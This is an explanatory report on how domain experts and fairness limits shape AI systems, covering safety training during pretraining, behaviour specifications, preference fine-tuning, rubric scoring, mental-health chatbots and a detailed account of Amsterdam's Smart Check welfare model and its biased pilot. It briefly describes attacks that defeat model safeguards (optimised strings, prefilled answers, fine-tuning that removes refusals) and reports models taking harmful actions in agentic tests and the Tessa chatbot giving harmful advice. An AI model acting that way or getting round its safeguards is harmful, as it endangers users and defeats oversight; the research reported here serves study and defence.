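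Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. No domain experts wrote the examples either, so we don't yet know whether a few thousand clinician-written consultations would make a health chatbot more careful in the same way.

### When to start

If early work matters, a model should become safer the sooner its developers start safety training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this by changing the starting point. They pretrained four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens, and used three interventions:

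- They rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger.
- They turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which the model refuses a request.
- They scattered a marker through harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two.

Before the starting point, each model was trained only on text that the researchers considered safe, so a late start didn't mean a long period of training on harmful material. The average in the table covers seven tests of general ability, including TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

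| Interventions start after | Tokens of safe text only | Tokens with interventions | Average score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Starting early did not make the models less capable overall. The models that started early did about twice as well on TriviaQA as those that started late or never. These early-start models also complied slightly more often with harmless requests.

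The researchers measured safety by how often the models complied with harmful requests. They generated answers in two ways. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The other method, SafeBeam, develops ten possible answers at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the harmful-text marker. The best starting point depended on which method they used.

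| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against strings of text optimised to defeat safeguards | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text throughout pretraining was the least safe afterwards. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language. SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the marker and harmful text, so it would benefit if the model had all of pretraining to learn that link.

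The models that started earlier also saw more safety text, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text did not consistently produce a safer model. They measured the spread for ordinary sampling by generating answers with five random seeds, apparently without repeating the pretraining, so four newly pretrained models might rank differently. The models were also tiny by current standards.

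Other experiments also favour acting before fine-tuning, though not necessarily at the beginning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added short reflections on safety to the training text, then attacked the models by writing the first words of their answers. The attack succeeded less often when the reflections were in the pretraining text than when they came only afterwards. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 10% of training before fine-tuning gave most of the benefit.

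This makes the method affordable for more teams. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, a full run costs about $80,000, and a tenth of a run costs about $8,000. A hospital group could pay that to adapt a small open-weight model, but adapting a model the size of Kimi would cost far more.

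### Writing down how the model should behave

Examples show a model what to do in particular cases, but nobody can write an example for every case. AI companies therefore also write documents that set out the behaviour they intend. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, and say that it plays a crucial role in training. They thank reviewers from outside the company, so domain experts can contribute to a document of this kind without knowing any machine learning.

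A company can use the document to decide which answers to reward in fine-tuning. It can also train the model on text about the document first. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this between pretraining and fine-tuning, using generated texts that discussed the intended behaviour. These included internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which document the texts discussed. The researchers theorise that demonstrations alone teach a model what to do but not why, so it fails in unfamiliar situations.

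A rule for the symptom checker might read "recommend an ambulance for chest pain that spreads to the arm". A better entry would add that the pain can be a sign of a heart attack, that some people feel it in the jaw or back instead, and that a needless trip does far less harm than a missed emergency. Emergency doctors can write those reasons down in an afternoon. The model then has some basis for answering a user who mentions only an aching jaw and sweating.

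Anthropic reports that training its models on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved their behaviour, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This evidence and Li and colleagues' study both come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic has an interest in the method. A company that can't train its supplier's model can still put its behaviour document in the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This is cheap, and the document is easy to change, but the model may follow instructions less reliably than habits it learned in training.

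### Fine-tuning on expert judgements

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, experts write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Choosing between two answers takes less time than writing one, so developers also collect comparisons. A nurse might read two replies to a message about a child's fever and choose the better one. A common way to learn from her choice is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce

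loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)) − log(π(*b*) / π₀(*b*))])

Here *a* is the reply she chose and *b* the one she rejected. The model in training gives a reply the probability π, and the model before fine-tuning gave it π₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, and β is 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41.

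The formula includes the nurse's choice but not her reasons. If both replies fail to mention that a stiff neck with a fever needs urgent care, training will still favour one of them. Experts should be able to reject both and write a third. Developers should also ask for a reason in at least some cases, since a nurse may have picked a reply for its kind tone rather than its medical advice.

Training a model on comparisons can take many examples. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety, all from existing collections. Few companies could get that many from clinicians, and the teaching specialists who wrote dialogues for a university chatbot tired after two or three at a time. A small set may be enough if it teaches the right thing. Anthropic reports that training a model on a small set of conversations, in which it advised users on ethical dilemmas, stopped it from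 taking harmful actions in very different tests, where it worked on its own with software tools.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. The mathematics exercises in Sam and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with safety, but such training is known to weaken a model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, ineffective. Models whose pretraining text had been filtered still lacked the harmful knowledge. If the symptom-checker company fine-tunes its supplier's model on polite, accurate health advice, it should repeat every safety test afterwards, including those the original model passed.

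### Scoring answers with a rubric

Rubrics let experts judge thousands of answers without reading each one. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses them on a large scale. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item in a rubric has a criterion, a number of points that can be positive or negative, and a record of whether the answer met it. Either experts or a language model can do the marking. The score for one answer is

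score = points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points

Suppose someone tells the symptom checker that his chest has felt tight since morning and his left arm aches. It tells him in plain words to call an ambulance because these can be signs of a heart attack, but suggests he take an antacid first to see if it helps. The criteria and points below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
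|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains that these can be signs of a heart attack | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises the user not to drive to hospital | +3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain words | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests trying a remedy at home first | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer scores 9 out of 20 points, or 45%. Without the penalty for dangerous advice, it would score 85%.

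A single percentage can still hide a fatal omission. An answer that says only "call an ambulance now" in technical language scores 10 out of 20, the same as one that mentions a heart attack, advises against driving and uses plain words, but never says to call for help. The company should therefore make a few criteria mandatory and use the total only to compare answers that meet them.

Expert-written tests can also reward the wrong thing. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A health rubric could have a similar weakness if most of its points reward mentioning things, because a long answer will mention more of them. The symptom-checker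 company can check for this by scoring some deliberately long, unhelpful answers.

A public test may be too general to replace a rubric written for a particular system. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to check language-model systems for demeaning or unfavourable portrayals of social groups. All 12 had turned down public tests that were not specific enough to their system, and many had made their own. One found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using public tests because the model might have trained on the answers.

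Some interviewees also didn't know what to do with a result. One asked, "when will this number become problematic?" The symptom-checker company can avoid this problem by using the launch limits from its ethical review. Harvey and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and few people responded, so the interviews show what difficulties exist but not how common they are.

### Three mental-health chatbots

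Experts can contribute to a product early, late or only in its first version, as three mental-health chatbots show. Therabot's developers built it on dialogues written by clinicians, then tested it in a randomised trial. Unlike a rubric, a trial can show whether people's symptoms improve. To find out whether the clinicians' dialogues caused any improvement, the developers would have to compare Therabot with a chatbot trained on other text. Written dialogues, like Watson for Oncology's invented patients, also include only the problems their writers thought of.

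OpenAI brought in more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses after the product was in wide use. Involving them this late has one advantage, since they can learn from how people in distress actually write to a chatbot. But by then many such people had already received answers that no clinician had checked.

The measured improvement from such an effort depends on how consistently clinicians judge the answers. In a hypothetical case, bad answers fall from 20% to 5%, a 75% reduction, but each clinician misjudges one in ten answers, whether good or bad. A clinician would then count 26% of the old answers as bad (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1) and 14% of the new ones (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), so the reduction would appear to be only 46%. Two such clinicians, making their mistakes independently, would agree on 82% of answers. A company should therefore publish its clinicians' rate of agreement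 beside any claim of improvement.

Experts wrote the original content for Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders. Its vendor later added generative features, which let it compose its own replies, and Tessa gave users harmful advice. Experts can't check in advance every reply a generative model might produce, as they can with a fixed script. General models also learn from a lot of ordinary diet advice, and tips on cutting calories that suit many people can endanger someone with an eating disorder.

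An organisation that buys a chatbot can guard against this in its contract. It can forbid the vendor from changing how the software produces replies until clinicians have reviewed the change and the new version has passed the full set of safety tests. It can also keep the old scripted version ready, so staff can switch back the same day if a user reports a dangerous reply.

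## Setting fairness limits and testing them in a pilot

A contract that demands new tests after every change is useful only if somebody has decided what counts as failing. For dangerous advice, a company can set a maximum number of missed emergencies. Limits on unfair treatment are harder to set because the same model can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. The work has four parts, and a team should finish the first two before it trains anything:

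1. Describe in plain words what an error does to a person, and choose a measure that counts those errors.
2. Set a limit on the gap between groups, and a stopping rule that says which results will end the project and who will end it.
3. Test the model on past cases, group by group.
4. Run a pilot on new cases, with a comparison group that goes through the old process.

Amsterdam did much of this for Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Outsiders could examine both the model and its results, which is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies have deployed.

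### From a harm to a number

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, draws on interviews with 14 data professionals in Dutch public and semi-public bodies. Some of their organisations describe the disadvantage in everyday language before looking for a statistic to measure it. Others choose a fairness measure by answering a few questions in a decision tree. Weerts advises caution with such tools, because an organisation must be able to explain why the measure suits its own system.

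The right fairness measure depends on whom an error harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. When a screening test leads to a second look, the false negative rate (the share of people with the condition whom the test misses) may matter most. When the decision is whether to detain someone, the false positive rate (the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags) may matter most. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs calibration, meaning that a given score represents the same probability in every group.

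The hospital group's program is like the screening test because its worst error is missing a sick patient. In a welfare check, the most harmful error is investigating someone who did nothing wrong.

No single limit suits every system. American employment guidelines contain a four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Weerts points out that the rule doesn't apply in the Netherlands, and that even in the United States it can't prove or disprove discrimination by itself. Several of the data professionals thought the choice of an acceptable gap should not be left to them. The wording of a limit also affects how people judge it. Selection rates of 25% and 30% differ by 5 percentage points, but the same gap sounds worse when the second rate is described as 20% higher than the first.

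A stopping rule for a welfare model might require the city to end the pilot if the model wrongly flags one group more than 1.25 times as often as another, or if its flags are right no more often than caseworkers' flags. (The 1.25 figure is invented.) The rule should also set a minimum number of cases, because in a group of ten people, one extra flag moves the rate by ten percentage points.

### What Amsterdam set out to build

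When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

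Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find errors in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

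Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an additive model so that staff could see how much each input had contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the case deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

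The label, whether an application was "investigation-worthy", came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who leads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, told the reporters that historical data carries historical bias.

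The city assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. After the council's first comments in autumn 2021, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

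The city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input valuable, which fairly describes its effect on the inputs but not on the decision to continue. Amsterdam's elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

### Four measures of one model

When the city first tested the model, in May 2022, the results differed depending on the measure. The table compares applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

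| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Of everyone in the group, how many did the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flagged, how many did it flag wrongly? | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, how many did it flag wrongly? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who needed no investigation, how many did it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |

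Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of the flags against them were wrong. Someone could have defended the model by reporting only that measure.

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because a team only has to check the people the model flagged. For the false positive rate, the team also needs to know which of the others had nothing wrong with their applications. Weerts explains that the team can't reliably learn this from records of past checks, because they leave out anyone who wasn't checked.

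The disadvantage of the false positive share is that it depends on a group's base rate, the share of its applications that really deserve investigation. If *p* is the base rate, then

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives the base rates behind the table:

- Non-Dutch: *p* = 1 − 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.60
- Dutch: *p* = 1 − 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.47

Both rates are far higher than the roughly 7% of people caseworkers normally flagged, so these were not typical applications. The rates are also based on staff judgements, and bias in those judgements may account for some of the 13-point gap between the groups.

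Suppose the city had met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 15% of each group. The false positive rate would then have been 37.5% for non-Dutch applicants (0.15 / 0.40) and 28.3% for Dutch applicants (0.15 / 0.53). A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about a third more likely to be investigated.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, 60% of applications from one group and 47% from the other deserve investigation. In both groups, the model finds 60% of the applications that deserve investigation, and a third of its flags are wrong.

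| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that deserve investigation | 600 | 470 |
| Correct flags | 360 | 282 |
| Wrong flags | 180 | 141 |
| Applications that need no investigation | 400 | 530 |
| False positive rate | 45.0% | 26.6% |

The model finds the same share of errors in both groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each, but the false positive rates differ widely. The group with more errors receives more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones. It also has fewer people without errors, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

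Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the relationship in one equation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, an imperfect model can't give them both the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR).

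This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica called it biased because its error rates differed between black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so if the ratings were equally reliable, the error rates had to differ.

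Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people with the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a further proof that, when base rates differ, a method can achieve at most one of equal flagging rates, equal error rates and calibration.

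These theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure at once, but they allow a team to reduce several gaps together. People often read more into them, as Lighthouse Reports does when it compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose that, in each group, a better model finds 90% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the gaps between the two groups, in percentage points.

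| Measure | Gap with the first model | Gap with the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 0 |

Every gap shrinks because the model makes fewer mistakes. A team that only shifts mistakes from one group to another is much more likely to face a trade-off, as Amsterdam did.

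Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if a team accepts small differences between groups, many models can satisfy several fairness measures that seem incompatible. However, under the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, the smaller the differences a team will accept, the closer its model must be to perfect prediction or its groups to equal base rates. Meeting several limits is much easier when two groups have base rates of 10% and 11% than when they have base rates of 47% and 60%, so a team should estimate its base rates before it promises to do so.

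### Changing the weights

In the first tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They turned to reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

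weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Here is how it would work on 1,000 invented cases, 600 of them from applicants with a Western nationality.

| Nationality and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, deserved investigation | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, did not | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
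| Non-Western, did not | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases deserved investigation. After weighting, the figure was 51% for both. Weighting doesn't change the records, but it makes the model less likely to associate errors with the circumstances of non-Western applicants.

Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same directions. In the next tests, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. The trade-off was a substantially larger gap in the false discovery rate. The developers had not tried to correct the bias against men, and it remained. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for, widened.

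Reweighting aims to remove the difference between groups' labels, whatever caused it. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, removing the difference might bring the model closer to the truth. But Weerts warns that equalising the numbers doesn't guarantee that the right people benefit, because nobody knows which of the old labels were wrong.

If the labels are accurate, reweighting adds errors. Ionescu and colleagues simulated this case 3,000 times. When a minority group had the higher base rate, reweighting raised the share of its true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this group's results getting worse, and overall accuracy barely changed. With a decision tree, the two groups' miss rates were almost equal before reweighting and differed by 4.3 percentage points afterward. They advise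 teams to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

Their simulated models were also given each person's group, whereas Smart Check was not given anyone's nationality, so its weights could work only through inputs that varied with nationality, such as housing or past benefits. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the effects of fairness corrections are harder to predict in that situation.

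### The pilot

Until then, the city had tried the model on recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is a sensible step before a pilot because errors harm nobody. In the pilot, which ran for several months in 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and a flag could lead to an investigation.

The city had stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it judged applications better than staff. The pilot supported neither claim. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had built the model to reduce them, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation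 as those flagged by caseworkers.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract.

### Why the bias changed direction

The rise in investigations has a likely cause. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will give scores that are too high. To correct a score for a new base rate, convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 (0.56 / 0.44). If the base rate falls from 50% to 7%, the calculation is

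1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so the model could have sent people to investigators when the chance of finding anything was that low. This is a rough guide, because the 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share that were actually faulty. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed the excess by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

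Chance may account for part of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men, a ratio of 1.22. (These shares are invented.) The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −1.0 to +4.6 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. The city would have needed about 4,000 women and 4,000 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

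The city also had no clear comparison group. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. According to the register entry, employees checked the applications the model had already flagged. Such a check can catch a wrong flag, but it doesn't show whom a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

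A comparison group matters here because the pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been earlier. This may be a coincidence, or something about the applications or the way staff judged them may have produced the pattern regardless of who did the screening.

The city could have tested this by randomly sending half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then having investigators judge the flagged ones without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. If women had received more wrong flags in both halves, the cause would probably have been outside the model.

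Investigators would also need to examine a random sample of unflagged applications to find out what both methods missed. Weerts's interviewees reported resistance to this, because inspectors see little point in checking applications that are almost certainly in order. The sample would also have to be large. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 will contain about nine fraudulent ones, too few to compare groups. Each check also burdens someone who has probably done nothing wrong, so a city might limit these checks to documents it already holds.

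### A failure, or a stopping rule that worked?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a failure of the method. Amsterdam consulted experts and welfare recipients, chose a model that people could inspect, tested it for bias and corrected what it found, but the model was still biased and no better than the caseworkers.

The same events can also count as a success, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results and withdrew it. Rotterdam, by comparison, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

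The second reading seems more accurate, since the pilot was meant to reveal this kind of problem. But Amsterdam's stopping rule was weak. Although the developers knew that uncorrected bias would end the project, the published accounts include no agreed figure for how much bias was too much. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias".

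A written limit would have given them a way to settle the argument. Under the invented rule of 1.25, the 22% gap between women and men would have passed, but the model would still have failed the other half of the rule because its flags were right no more often than the caseworkers'.

Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers who had shown bias in the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. If stopping means returning to the old process, the stopping rule should therefore include a plan for dealing with that process's faults.

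Some critics think the aim was wrong from the start. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said its members had distrusted the system from the beginning. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might expose groups such as migrant women to discrimination. He objected mainly to judging people by data about others' past behaviour. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, raised the possibility of spending the money on more staff to contact residents in person.

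Meeting fairness limits wouldn't resolve this objection, since a model that made equally few mistakes in every group would still subject welfare applicants to suspicion. De Zwart's alternative would also make errors, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. Weerts describes a similar system for finding people who miss out on a state allowance. The false negative rate mattered most there, because the people harmed are those who never hear about the money. Amsterdam could have had this discussion in 2019, before it chose a label.

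### Testing again after a change

Once the developers changed the weights, Smart Check was in effect a new model, and a higher cut-off would have changed its behaviour again. The chatbot Tessa did harm after its vendor added generative features, which shows the danger of treating a changed system as already tested. In an interview with Livingston (2026), in *Q&A*, Jing Tian, an information-systems researcher at Penn State, compares fairness to cybersecurity. She argues that organisations have to monitor fairness continuously and make someone responsible for responding to problems.

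A team should repeat its tests when it retrains the model, changes the inputs or the cut-off, or starts to use the system on different people. It should also repeat them after a change in the law, because new eligibility rules can make past decisions a poor guide to present ones, as Weerts notes. Each round should cover every group the team can measure, including those the change was not meant to affect, since reweighting by nationality made matters worse for parents. It should also use cases that played no part in choosing the change, because otherwise the team may only have adjusted the model until one set of test results looked fair.

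The team also needs to keep each version of the model and the exact data used to test it. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model no longer matched the city's own bias report. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. Other public bodies could let outsiders check their systems in the same way, although the outsiders would have to trust officials to report the totals honestly.

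## Why teams leave this work late or undone

Amsterdam gave Smart Check several years, outside advice and about half a million euros. Most teams get far less. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies handle fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns when they build AI. All are peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to August 2025 that involved practitioners directly, for example through interviews or surveys. The review excludes studies that covered only public bodies, so it offers little evidence about projects like Amsterdam's.

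Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that met their own criteria. They know the field well, but they were partly reviewing their own work.

### What has improved and what has not

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Later studies describe much wider awareness. The earlier and later studies mostly involved different people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

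Companies have also created jobs dedicated to responsible AI, including engineering and design roles. Early studies describe developers who found bias by chance or raised it in casual conversation, while studies since 2023 more often describe regular tests. Some teams now look for bias while they are still deciding what to predict, which Passi and Barocas rarely saw in their 2017 fieldwork.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. A similar number found that practitioners lacked the necessary training. In one study, participants tried to remove bias just by deleting sex from the inputs. In another, many participants ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

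More than 100 papers found the available guidelines and tools too general. Many tools test a finished model's output but offer little help with earlier work such as labelling data or choosing what to predict. Only 19 papers proposed something designed for a particular field, product or stage of development.

These figures count papers that mention a problem, not companies that have it. Interviews, which 106 of the papers used, can reveal why a team skipped a test, but not whether a new rule would have made the product fairer. Only two papers used controlled experiments. The obstacles are therefore much better documented than the remedies, and companies have tried most of the remedies without a comparison group.

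### Time and money

Staff who check for bias often have to work within schedules and budgets set by the team building the product. Suppose a 12-week project reserves its last two weeks for fairness tests, and managers won't move the launch date. If the ten weeks of development overrun by 15%, a fairly ordinary delay, the time for testing shrinks from two weeks to half a week.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. They found that fairness often received lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. In other studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that lack of time limited them to superficial checks. Some of their colleagues avoided this work altogether and chose projects with better resources.

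One remedy is to fit the checks into work a team already does. Earlier research had found that fairness checklists rarely became part of daily work, but in 2024 researchers saw data scientists and product managers rewriting the items on one to suit their own tools. Some companies have also made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, which gives people a reason to write it, though not necessarily to act on what it reveals. Starting the tests in the first weeks of a project would also help, because delays in development couldn't then use up all the time for them.

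### Experts and confidential data

Good domain experts are expensive and busy. In two of the reviewed studies, the staff responsible for ethics wanted experts to help test models, but attempts to involve them failed because the budget was too small and the experts' schedules did not match the project's. Doctors and pharmacists often can't attend several sessions, so a team may get one meeting with an expert and then have to guess the answers to later questions.

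Teams have had some success making the task smaller. The diabetes tool took no more than half an hour of each healthcare worker's time, and the university chatbot team paid experts to write dialogues on their own schedule. Neither arrangement replaces a long conversation about how records are created, so a team with little money should probably spend it on that conversation first, before choosing a label.

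Even an expert with time to help may not be allowed to see the data. Every healthcare study in the review reported that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. A doctor who can't see real records has to comment on a summary, which may leave out the odd entries she would have recognised.

Developers who can't see patient records can invent them, but Watson for Oncology showed the risk of relying on invented patients. Running outsiders' code on the real data, as Amsterdam did for journalists, works for measuring error rates, but totals don't show why one patient's blood test is missing. To find out, the hospital group could ask a nurse or doctor already allowed to see the records to review them and describe the patterns to the developers without naming any patients.

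### Reviewers without authority

Deng and colleagues report that review boards with members from several departments or from outside the company are still fairly rare, and that those that exist often lack clear authority, enough resources or a place in the development process. If a board can only advise, a product manager with a deadline can launch despite its objections. Practitioners in several studies met resistance from senior managers when their proposals would cost money or delay a launch.

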